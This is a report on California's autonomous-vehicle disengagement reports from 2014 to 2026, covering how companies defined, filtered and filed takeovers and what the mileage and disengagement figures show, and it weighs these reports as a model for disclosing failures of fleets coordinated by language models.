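# California's disengagement reports as a model for disclosing failures of vehicle fleets coordinated by language models

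## Background to California's reports and to language-model fleets

California's disengagement reports were yearly filings by companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads. Each company listed every time a person or the vehicle itself switched off the self-driving technology because it had failed or because safety required it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required the reports under rules that took effect in September 2014. It ended the requirement on April 28, 2026, and replaced it with regular reports on other kinds of events.

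Crash reporting covers only failures that end in a collision, while the disengagement reports extended to failures that hurt nobody because a person took over in time. This makes them an obvious precedent for disclosure rules on newer kinds of automation, such as fleets whose vehicles coordinate through large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Engineers have begun to put LLMs into cars, and researchers are testing ways for several cars to share information and plan through them.

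### Vehicles, people and permits

The vocabulary comes from California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, in the version the department adopted in 2026. An automated driving system is the combination of hardware and software that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes the real-time work of driving in traffic, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning the next maneuver, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations and waypoints. The exclusion hardly matters for a single car carrying a passenger to a known address, but if one program decides where every car in a fleet goes next, a serious fault in that program might not count as a fault in driving.

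The rules apply to vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may call on the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car needs no such person in the conditions it was designed for. The rules do not cover Level 2 systems, which steer and brake under constant human supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026), so customers' takeovers never generated disengagement reports.

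A test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches both the road and the system, and must be able to take over at once. A remote assistant works from another location and advises a vehicle that cannot handle a situation, for instance by giving it a new goal, but does not drive it. Anyone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver. All three are defined as natural persons, and dispatching counts as remote support only when "a remotely located human" does it. These definitions would therefore not cover a language model that gave stranded cars the same advice as a remote assistant.

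Companies progress through three permits, for drivered testing, driverless testing and deployment. Drivered testing requires a test driver in the seat. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside a testing program, which in practice means service to the public. Earlier rules did not require companies to take the stages in order. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before moving to the next, and a maker of heavy trucks must complete 500,000.

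In March 2026 the Senate committee counted 30 holders of drivered testing permits, 6 of driverless testing permits and only 3 of deployment permits. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), written for a hearing that June, lists 36 drivered permits and is inconsistent about how many companies still hold a deployment permit. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, certainly holds one.

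Disengagement reporting applied only to testing permits, so what the public learned also depended on the type of permit. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's figures, but the disengagement reports included none of the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

### Dates and regulators

In 2012 the California legislature passed SB 1298, which allowed testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads and left the detailed rules to the DMV. Those rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the history notes in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 227.02*. From the start they required companies to report disengagements as well as accidents, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported. In April 2018 the DMV extended the rules to driverless testing and deployment, and passenger service began in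 2021.

The California DMV issued a draft of its next overhaul in August 2024, opened the formal procedure in April 2025, revised the text twice after public comment and adopted it on April 28, 2026. The new rules replaced disengagement reports with reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and mileage. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department said the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

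The DMV decides whether, where and under what conditions an autonomous vehicle may drive. Until 2026 its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut a fleet's size, hours or territory, or require a test driver on board.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates commercial passenger service. Companies may charge fares only in its deployment programs, and they need a DMV deployment permit before they can enter one, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. For example, when Waymo wanted to serve more of Northern and Southern California, the DMV approved the larger territory, and Waymo then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. CPUC (2026) answered that request by letter on August 14. Companies in the commission's programs also file quarterly reports. Tesla does not,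 because its California rides run under an ordinary charter-party permit, the license a limousine company holds, according to the newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees the vehicle as a product. It investigates defects, handles recalls and can exempt unusual designs from federal standards. On July 30, 2026, it cleared Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to put up to 2,500 purpose-built vehicles a year into commercial use, though Zoox still needs California's permission to charge for rides there. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, under its Standing General Order of 2021. The SELF Drive Act, a bill before Congress in March 2026, may change this division between federal and state oversight. It would override state and local rules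 on autonomous vehicles and create a national database of crash and disengagement reports. California gave up its own disengagement reports in April 2026.

### Where a language model can sit in a fleet

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions, follow instructions and work through a problem in writing. A vision-language model takes images too, so it can describe camera footage, and a vision-language-action model also produces a driving path or a command.

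Many of these models write intermediate text before they give an answer. An investigator might take this text as an explanation of the model's driving, but a model can drive without writing it. *BLUE* (2026) describes a research design in which a small gate decides, at each camera frame, whether the model writes out its path as text or passes its internal numerical state directly to a planning module. When the model skips the writing, the planner still produces a path, but there is no text to keep. On recorded driving data, switching between the two worked better than always writing or never writing. Designers may therefore sometimes leave the text out to improve performance, not only to keep information secret or save resources.

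A fleet's language model can run inside one vehicle, where it interprets the scene or helps choose a maneuver. It can also handle messages between vehicles, so that one car sends a warning or a proposal in words and another acts on it. Or it can run in a central dispatcher that takes in data from many cars and directs them. The location affects how far a fault spreads. A dispatcher's mistake can reach every car it directs at the same time, whereas a misreading inside one car stays there unless other cars run the same model and encounter the same scene.

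### What runs on public roads in 2026

Public evidence shows language models in regular service on public roads only inside individual vehicles, where they play a supporting role. Waymo is the main case. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company was still "experimenting" with generative AI for driving in August 2025. That December, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a "Driving VLM", a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, which works beside a faster component that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space would carry on, but the Driving VLM contributes a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

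The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behavior and puts those on board. By August 2026 the company had passed 200 million driverless miles. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that vision-language models give the driving system "hints" but are "too slow for real-time control". A separate layer on board checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate".

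All this is Waymo's account of its own product, and neither of the company's posts gives a figure for how often a hint changes what a car does. It is good evidence that a language model has some part in driving decisions on public streets, but much weaker evidence about records. *ML at Waymo*, a slide presentation (Tsui, 2026), lists "rationales & text tokens" among the outputs of the company's model. That does not establish whether the smaller version in a car writes such rationales, or whether anyone stores them.

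Riders in Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, can use Gemini in the cabin, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). This passenger feature is not evidence of how the car drives.

Other companies intend to give such models a larger role. The Chinese carmaker XPeng is developing a second-generation vision-language-action model and planned to begin demonstration runs with an empty driver's seat in some areas by the end of 2026, according to ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026). The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's self-driving software, Alpamayo, which is built around the same type of model, for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe. Data collection for that fleet starts in Madrid in 2027, according to Lambert's *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (2026). A fleet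 of that size on one model would be a large test of common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes many vehicles fail together, even if the cars never communicated with each other.

As far as public evidence shows, vehicles coordinate through language models only in research settings. In *LANTERN* (2026), a driving model receives warnings in plain English, for example that a vehicle at a given position will soon cut into its lane. The researchers tested the model in simulation and then on 600 single frames from recordings of real driving, but it never controlled a real car. The recordings contained no such warnings, so the researchers picked scenes where the hazard could plausibly have arisen and compared the model's output with and without a warning. Its predicted paths were off sideways by an average of 1.93 meters, roughly half a traffic lane, though by only 0.15 meters on straight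 stretches.

The central arrangement also has a research prototype, V2V-LLM. *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a single language model that reasons over what several connected vehicles perceive. There is no public evidence that such a model directs a fleet on the road, or that cars negotiate through one in ordinary traffic. This is limited evidence that no such system is in use, since a company could add a language model to its dispatch software without announcing it.

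Published research supports this. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, reviewed 42 groups of studies, released between January 2023 and August 3, 2026, on transport systems built around models of this kind. They graded each on what it could do and where its developers had tested it. Of the fourteen most capable systems, thirteen had got no further than interactive simulation and one had reached controlled real-world tests. None of the 42 had reached sustained routine deployment. This seems to conflict with Waymo's account, but the review excluded reports without enough detail on method, so it would probably have left out a company's blog post.

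Sabir and colleagues also found that none of the 42 offered substantive evidence on robustness and failure. For a regulator, that gap is more troubling than the lack of deployments, because LLM-coordinated fleets could arrive on the road with almost no public record of how they fail. The obvious remedy is a duty to disclose failures, which California has had in some form since 2014. Does California's record support making such disclosure mandatory? And what changes when the part that failed is a language model and nobody has a record of its reasoning?

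## What counted as a disengagement and who decided

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, the former section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report that a test car's autonomous mode had gone off on only two grounds, so they did not have to report every time a person took the wheel. The failure ground applied "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". The safety ground applied when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For a car with nobody in the driver's seat, the safety ground also covered any danger to the vehicle, its occupants or the public that made it necessary to switch the system off.

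The word "detected" left a large gap because, in practice, the car's own software did most of the detecting, by checking its sensors, its computers and the links between them. When a system overlooks a pedestrian, those checks still pass, so it usually raises no alarm. Such an error could reach the state only on the safety ground, and only if the test driver noticed it in time. The same would apply if a language model described a scene fluently but wrongly.

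The word "requires" was harder to apply. Suppose a driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, and engineers later work out that the car would have left enough room. Safe operation required the takeover judging by what the driver could see, but not by what the engineers later found. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* used the driver's view, describing the reports as covering cases in which the driver "suspected a problem". The regulation did not specify which view counted, so companies decided for themselves.

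The California DMV has given two incompatible accounts of what it wanted manufacturers to report. When it adopted the original definition, it said the wording would ensure that "manufacturers are not reporting each common or routine disengagement" (quoted in Waymo's *Disengagement Report*, 2016). In its 2026 reasons for repeal, it described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule's text supports the earlier account. The later one fits what a few companies did at certain times, but the rule never required them to do it.

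### From the road to the public file

The test driver usually initiated a disengagement. Waymo told its drivers to take control whenever they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or smooth the flow of traffic. The car recorded what led up to each takeover and flagged the event for engineers to review.

Companies had to start keeping data on disengagements as soon as they received a testing permit, but Section 227.50 set no retention period and did not list what the data had to include. A company running a language model could have complied without keeping the model's inputs, messages or reasoning text.

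The company then decided whether the event met the definition. If it did, the company entered it in an annual report on form OL 311R. It gave the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, whether the vehicle could operate without one, and who or what had initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger). It also had to describe the cause, including conditions such as weather, traffic or construction, plainly enough for a non-technical reader. The company also listed the miles each vehicle had driven in autonomous mode each month. The section did not require the company to name the software version that had been driving.

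The fields in the reports changed over the years. The original rule also required companies to report how long the driver took to assume control after a failure alert, which averaged 0.90 seconds in Waymo's 2016 filing. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) found that only the reports from 2015 to 2017 included this measure, and that before 2018 some companies did not clearly separate takeovers by the driver from those by the system. It also noted that the DMV supplied no list of causes, so researchers studying the filings each had to invent their own categories.

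Companies also invented their own labels for the causes of disengagements. Waymo attributed 51 of its 124 events in 2016 to a "software discrepancy" and 30 to an "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle", labels that give almost no detail about what the car did. The DMV objected to similar vagueness in the 2017 filings and got eight companies, including Waymo, Cruise, Nissan and Zoox, to clarify them, according to *California DMV's Request For Clarifications Show The Problems With Self-Driving Testing* (Walford, 2018). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had criticized the labels, praised the DMV for doing so. The companies' letters improved the descriptions of reported events but did not address takeovers that a company had never reported.

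Reports were due on January 1 and covered the twelve months to November 30. The DMV published them some weeks later, on January 31 in 2025 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025) and on February 20 in 2026 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). A takeover on December 1, 2024 therefore did not become public for almost fifteen months. New permit holders had even longer to report, because their first report ran from the date of the permit to November 30 of the following year. A company that received its permit in January 2023 did not have to report until January 2025. If it updated its software every few weeks, the earliest events in that report would have involved software it no longer used.

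### How companies narrowed the count

Waymo explained in unusual detail how it decided which disengagements to report. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, producing "many thousands" of disengagements a year, and the company considered the vast majority routine. It reported 124 to the state for 2016, at most a few percent of the total.

Waymo itself decided which disengagements counted as failures of the technology. It counted cases in which the software detected a problem that might affect safety and signaled the driver, with a distinct sound and visual alert, to take over immediately. Typical triggers were a lost connection between the main and backup systems, or abnormal readings from the sensors that track acceleration and position. Waymo did not count as failures the many other occasions when the car handed control back to the driver.

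Waymo's engineers replayed each driver takeover in a simulator to predict what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone, and how nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would have moved. They could then run thousands of variations with slightly different speeds, angles and timing to identify the events with "safety significance". Waymo did not say that it left an event out of the count whenever the simulator showed no danger. But The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) said that when a simulation showed the car would have coped, some companies might report the takeover and others might not.

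Simulation is a sensible way for engineers to study a near miss, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding whether to tell the public about one, because the company builds both the simulator and the car. The result depends on how the simulated cyclist behaves. If engineers program that cyclist to behave as the car's software expects real cyclists to, a mistaken expectation could both cause a takeover and make it look unnecessary afterwards. Replaying the event would be even less reliable for a language model that can produce different outputs from the same input, because one safe replay would not show that the car would have been safe on the day.

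This review mattered more as drivers came to initiate a larger share of disengagements. Google's first filing, according to Automotive Fleet, listed 272 failures that the software detected and 69 takeovers that drivers chose to make for safety. In 2023, Waymo attributed 191 disengagements to test drivers and only 21 to the system. By then, most of its count depended on a driver deciding to take over and the company then deciding whether the takeover was reportable.

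Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, read the safety ground narrowly. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes a case from San Francisco in November 2017. According to the company, a Cruise car was passing over a crosswalk when the light turned red, and the test driver took control and drove on through the intersection to avoid blocking the crosswalk. Cruise reported four disengagements for that month but did not include this takeover, explaining that there had been no system failure and no immediate safety need. That reading of the rule is tenable, but a car standing in a crosswalk can force pedestrians out into traffic, so another company could have correctly reported the same takeover.

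Cruise also used its own term, "qualifying disengagements", which it declined to define. It reported six over nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco in November 2016. A person involved in the testing told the news site The Information that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, in several dozen miles. At that rate, 2,300 miles would probably have produced more than a hundred. One unnamed person's account is weak evidence for a gap that large, but nobody outside the company could test the claim because Cruise would not define its term.

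Other companies counted disengagements differently. Jalopnik also reported that Nissan left out those at the start or end of a drive, while Nvidia included them. According to Brad Templeton's blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Apple reported every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, for the first half of one reporting year and only the significant ones after that. Its total for that year is therefore of little use even for judging Apple's own progress.

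### The dispute over routine takeovers

The companies had a good reason for not wanting to count every intervention. Test drivers are supposed to intervene early, and if each intervention worsened a company's public score, the company would have a motive to tell its drivers to wait a little longer. Waymo wrote in 2016 that it was not trying to minimize disengagements during testing and wanted to gather as much data as it safely could.

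Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, made a similar case in January 2020. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he said drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution in situations the car could have handled. He compared this to a passenger's urge to grab the wheel when something alarming happens. He also complained that companies chose easy demonstration routes and limited their cars' maneuvers to keep the number of disengagements down.

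That complaint weakens the argument for trusting the companies' own filtering. If companies would avoid cyclists and city streets to keep their numbers low, they also had reason to classify more takeovers as routine. Companies did care about their scores. Waymo (2019) publicized a 50 percent fall in its disengagement rate and wrote that the reports "assist the state in its understanding" of how well a self-driving car does its job. A year later, in a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2020), it said the metric offered no relevant insight into what its system could do.

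Outsiders could not settle the matter because Section 227.50 provided for no audit or independent reading of the logs. Hawkins, in *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing*, noted that the data could not be verified and found analysts divided on whether it had any value. Sam Abuelsamid of Navigant Research called the reports "utterly meaningless". Michael Ramsey of Gartner thought that, without other metrics, they gave an interesting view of companies' effort and general progress. Ramsey's view is reasonable for a company that uses the same method every year, but readers could not check this from the filings.

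Most takeovers were probably routine, and a company's engineers could best judge which ones were. The DMV could have let them decide which takeovers to report and still required the total number and the number excluded for each reason, but it never required those figures. Waymo voluntarily disclosed in its 2016 report that it had excluded thousands of events.

### Vehicles outside the rule

The reporting duty came with a testing permit, so companies never had to decide whether some takeovers counted. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) allowed members of the public to ride in a test car only if nobody paid for the trip, and it classed carrying people for a fee as deployment. The reporting rule could therefore cover a free test ride but not a paid ride in the same model of car, running the same software on the same street.

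State legislators tried to close this gap with a bill that did not become law. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024) states in its findings that the DMV "neither collects nor reports data" once a company moves from testing to full deployment. The bill would have required disengagement reports under both kinds of permit. It would also have widened the definition to include any case in which "a human intervention is needed", which would have removed much of the argument over what safety "requires".

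The rule covered driverless test cars, but its definition of a disengagement suited them badly. With no safety driver aboard, a disengagement could only be a stop order from a remote operations center or a software failure notice, according to Templeton's later post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. A car that stopped in traffic, waited for advice from a remote assistant and then drove on might never have left autonomous mode, so on a literal reading the company had no deactivation to report. This may help explain why Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, a year in which its cars drove more than two million driverless test miles and the company lost its permits. The Robot Report found no explanation for the zero. An LLM-coordinated fleet would widen this reporting gap, since one bad instruction from a central model could hold up twenty cars without any of them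 leaving autonomous mode.

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's were outside the rule too, but Tesla had to file reports because it held a testing permit. In the first round of filings, it claimed no disengagements and did not state its mileage, according to Collision Repair Magazine. It reported zero autonomous test miles in California for both 2017 and 2018. It said it was instead "shadow-testing" autonomous technology by collecting data from cars equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

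Tesla's zeros may have been correct, if it tested nothing at Level 3 or above on California's public roads. But an unfinished robotaxi that still needs supervision can look like a driver aid from the outside, and the company knows best which of the two it is building. The 2020 rules addressed part of this problem by stating that an employee's presence to monitor the car did not affect its classification. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the later overhaul, the California DMV went further, proposing to cover vehicles "designed with the goal of" driving without human monitoring and to use any relevant information available to it when judging a vehicle's level.

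### Six takeovers in an invented week

In this invented example, a company holds both a drivered testing permit and a deployment permit. In one week, its test cars drive 2,000 miles in autonomous mode, and its staff take over five times in test cars and once in a car in paid service.

Under the strict reading, a company counts every takeover in a test car that followed a detected fault or that the driver had a safety reason to make, given what the driver knew at the time. Under the lenient reading, it counts only those takeovers that its later review confirms were responses to a genuine failure or an immediate danger.

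| Takeover | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Software fault.** The link to the backup computer drops and an alarm sounds. | Counts: the system detected a failure | Counts: the failure was genuine |
| **Precaution.** A cyclist wobbles and the driver brakes. A simulation later shows a safe gap. | Counts: the driver saw a danger | Left out: the car would have coped |
| **End of shift.** The driver switches the system off and parks. | Left out: no failure or danger | Left out: no failure or danger |
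| **Planned test.** Engineers disconnect a camera to check that the alarm works. | Counts: the system detected a failure | Left out: engineers staged the failure |
| **Approved area.** The car nears the edge of the area it is designed for and hands over in good time. | Counts: it could not safely go on alone | Left out: the system worked as designed |
| **Paid service.** An employee grabs the wheel as the car drifts toward oncoming traffic. | Left out: deployment permit | Left out: deployment permit |
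| **Total** | **4** | **1** |

The company could report one disengagement every 500 miles or one every 2,000 miles for the same week of driving. Neither figure would include the drift toward oncoming traffic, the most dangerous of the six events. If the company followed Nvidia's practice and counted the end of a drive as a disengagement, the strict total would rise to five.

Planned tests are the hardest case to classify. The original rule required companies to state whether a disengagement had resulted from a planned test, which suggests that the DMV expected the reports to include such events. The later version dropped this requirement. While it was in force, companies could take "planned test" to mean an ordinary test drive as well as a staged fault. Waymo wrote that all 124 of its disengagements in 2016 had occurred during planned testing, although it blamed ten of them on other road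 users behaving recklessly.

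## What the disengagement filings showed, 2015 to 2025

Companies reported about 41 million miles of autonomous test driving in eleven yearly sets of filings. Google drove almost all of the early miles. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, counted 460,097 miles in the first set, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, and found that Google had driven 92 percent of them. Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, drove 97 percent of the next year's more than 600,000 miles, according to Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* (2017). More companies then filed reports. The state received 48 for 2018, covering more than 2 million miles, up from about 500,000 the year before, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019).

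Mileage dipped in 2020, doubled to 4.1 million miles in 2021, according to dot.LA, and rose to 5.7 million in 2022, according to Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone*. California DMV reported 9,068,861 miles for 2023 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024), including 3,267,792 without a driver. The next year the total halved and driverless testing fell to 552,895 miles, according to California DMV. The main reason was probably that Cruise had lost its permits. The last filings, which covered testing up to November 30, 2025, again totaled more than 9 million miles. Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly.

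The DMV's yearly announcements added up the miles but not the disengagements. The counts of disengagements therefore come from researchers, and they leave gaps.

| Year to November 30 | Test miles | Disengagements | Companies filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 460,097 | included in 2016 | 7 |
| 2016 | over 600,000 | 5,326 (both years) | 11 (both years) |
| 2017 | about 500,000 | included in 2018 | – |
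| 2018 | 2.05 million | about 154,500 (both years) | 48 |
| 2019 | 2,888,593 | – | 60 |
| 2020 | 1,986,361 | – | 63 |
| 2021 | 4,091,517 | – | – |
| 2022 | 5.7 million | 8,216 | 23 with disengagements |
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 6,562 | 18 with disengagements |
| 2024 | 4,498,066 | – | – |
| 2025 | over 9 million | – | – |

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives a figure of 5,326 disengagements. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) counted 159,840 up to November 2018. The increase of about 154,500 has little to do with cars getting worse, because two companies filed about 147,000 of the disengagements, according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) identifies the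 two as Apple and Uber. Apple had for a time reported even ordinary software warnings.

Apple's filings also distorted the later totals. The company reported about 73 percent of the disengagements in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023. Between those years the statewide count fell by a fifth, but the combined count for all other companies rose by about half, from roughly 2,200 to 3,400. Anyone using the statewide total to measure safety would have got the direction of change wrong for most of the industry.

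*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) gives disengagement counts for 2019 to 2021, including 18,344 for 2019. Its yearly mileages agree with the state's except in 2022, when it seems to omit driverless testing. Its company figures are unreliable. It lists about 11,000 miles for Cruise over the whole study period, but Cruise reported 831,039 for 2019 alone, according to The Robot Report. Its disengagement counts therefore need confirmation from a second source.

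### Waymo, Zoox and Nuro in 2025

*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives figures for three companies from the last set of filings. Their miles add up to about 4.72 million. This is consistent with the state's total, which comes to roughly 4.8 million miles with a test driver aboard once driverless miles are subtracted. The group's mileages therefore almost certainly cover only this kind of testing, and these three companies did nearly all of it.

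| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 23,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 740 |

The ranges in the table allow for chance. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. Nuro had 244 disengagements, which gives a standard deviation of about 15.6. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives 213 to 275 disengagements, and dividing Nuro's 157,561 miles by each gives its range. Zoox's range is wide because it rests on only 20 disengagements. All three ranges are probably too narrow, since disengagements come in clusters. A bad software release or a confusing construction site can cause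 a dozen in a week.

Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024, with 103 disengagements and an uncertainty range of about 1,700 to 2,500 miles, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall to 646. Nuro's software may have been worse, but the company may also have moved to harder streets, begun testing a new vehicle or told its drivers to intervene earlier. The figures don't show which of these explanations is correct. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, presented the fall simply as poor performance.

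Comparing companies is harder still, and the California DMV itself warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". On these numbers, Zoox reported a third as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, and the ranges do not overlap, so the difference in reported rates is unlikely to be due to chance. But that difference does not show that Zoox had the better driving system.

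Differences in road type alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose two companies run identical software that needs a takeover once every 2,000 miles on city streets and once every 20,000 miles on freeways. If one drives 90 percent of its miles in the city and the other drives 90 percent on freeways, the first will average about 2,200 miles per disengagement and the second about 10,500. An analyst could correct for this with separate mileages for each type of road, but companies reported the road type only for disengagements and gave one monthly mileage total per vehicle.

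The number of takeovers also depends on which maneuvers a company tests. A company that practices unprotected left turns all day will record more takeovers than one that avoids them. Companies also used their own rules to decide which takeovers to report, so the same week of driving could produce one reportable event or four.

### Trends over time

A series from one company is better evidence, provided that its methods stay roughly the same. Google's first filing showed one disengagement per 1,244 miles. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* cites The Robot Report's figures of 5,128 miles per disengagement for 2016 and 5,596 for 2017, and Waymo's own figure of about 11,000 for 2018. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo recorded 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles in 2019, or one per 13,182. The 2025 figure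 was 19,234, about fifteen times the first, and most of the early gain came in a single year.

Some of this is surely real progress. Nobody outside the company can tell how much, because the roads and the software changed, and the review that decided which takeovers counted may have changed too. In early 2021, Cruise announced an average of one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles for 2020, according to The Robot Report. The word "reportable" suggests that some takeovers were left out of the count.

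The most careful statistical treatment came from Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. They used filings from December 2017 to November 2019, because only from that date did companies give the exact day of each event rather than a monthly total. They chose the four companies that had tested most extensively, and found these rates:

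| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 |

A two-year average hides any improvement during that period, so Hong and colleagues modeled disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate can change from day to day. For vehicle *i* on day *t*, the expected rate of disengagements is λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t), where xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the whole fleet's baseline rate per thousand miles, which falls if the software improves.

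They fitted several curves to that decline. One, the Musa–Okumoto model, comes from research on ordinary software and sets λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t). The rate starts at θ₂ and falls quickly at first, then more slowly as engineers run out of easy faults to fix. They also fitted a curve with no fixed formula to check whether the simpler ones were adequate, and added a term that allows some vehicles to fail more often than others.

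The method suits the question well, but it can't distinguish a company that starts to leave out more takeovers from one that fixes its software, because λ₀ falls in both cases. The model also has to spread each vehicle's monthly mileage evenly over the days of the month, because companies did not report daily figures. Between the table and the 2025 filings, Zoox went from one disengagement per 1,686 miles to one per 60,682, which shows how much a single company's figure can change.

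Trends in disengagement rates are hard to interpret because test drivers' behavior changes along with the car. Dixit and colleagues compared the months in the first set of filings and found that when the system switched itself off more often per mile, drivers also took over more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They attributed this mainly to trust, since a driver who has seen the system switch itself off will intervene sooner. If so, falling disengagement rates exaggerate progress, because drivers become less quick to intervene as the car improves. But poor software or difficult roads in a given month could also increase both kinds of disengagement. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz had separated the two kinds, so there was little data to test these explanations.

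*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that reported disengagements had declined while distances grew, and concluded that inconsistent reporting made them an unreliable measure of technical progress. That is a fair reading of the record, but the article is less reliable on the rule itself, which it describes as requiring monthly reports with software versions and GPS coordinates, neither of which California required.

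### Causes in the companies' own words

Zhang and colleagues reproduce some of the causes that companies gave, which were supposed to be in plain language. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready" in 2015, Tesla wrote "Follower Output Invalid" in 2016, Waymo wrote "Disengage for a software discrepancy" in 2017, and Uber wrote "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" in 2018. The start-up Nullmax blamed "too big rain" in 2019, which is easier to understand than the others.

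Longer entries were not always more informative. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) quotes a 2023 entry in which the driver judged that the car was too close to the edge of its lane. The entry then gives "Root cause: object, lane detection or other issue," which fills in the root-cause field without ruling out any cause.

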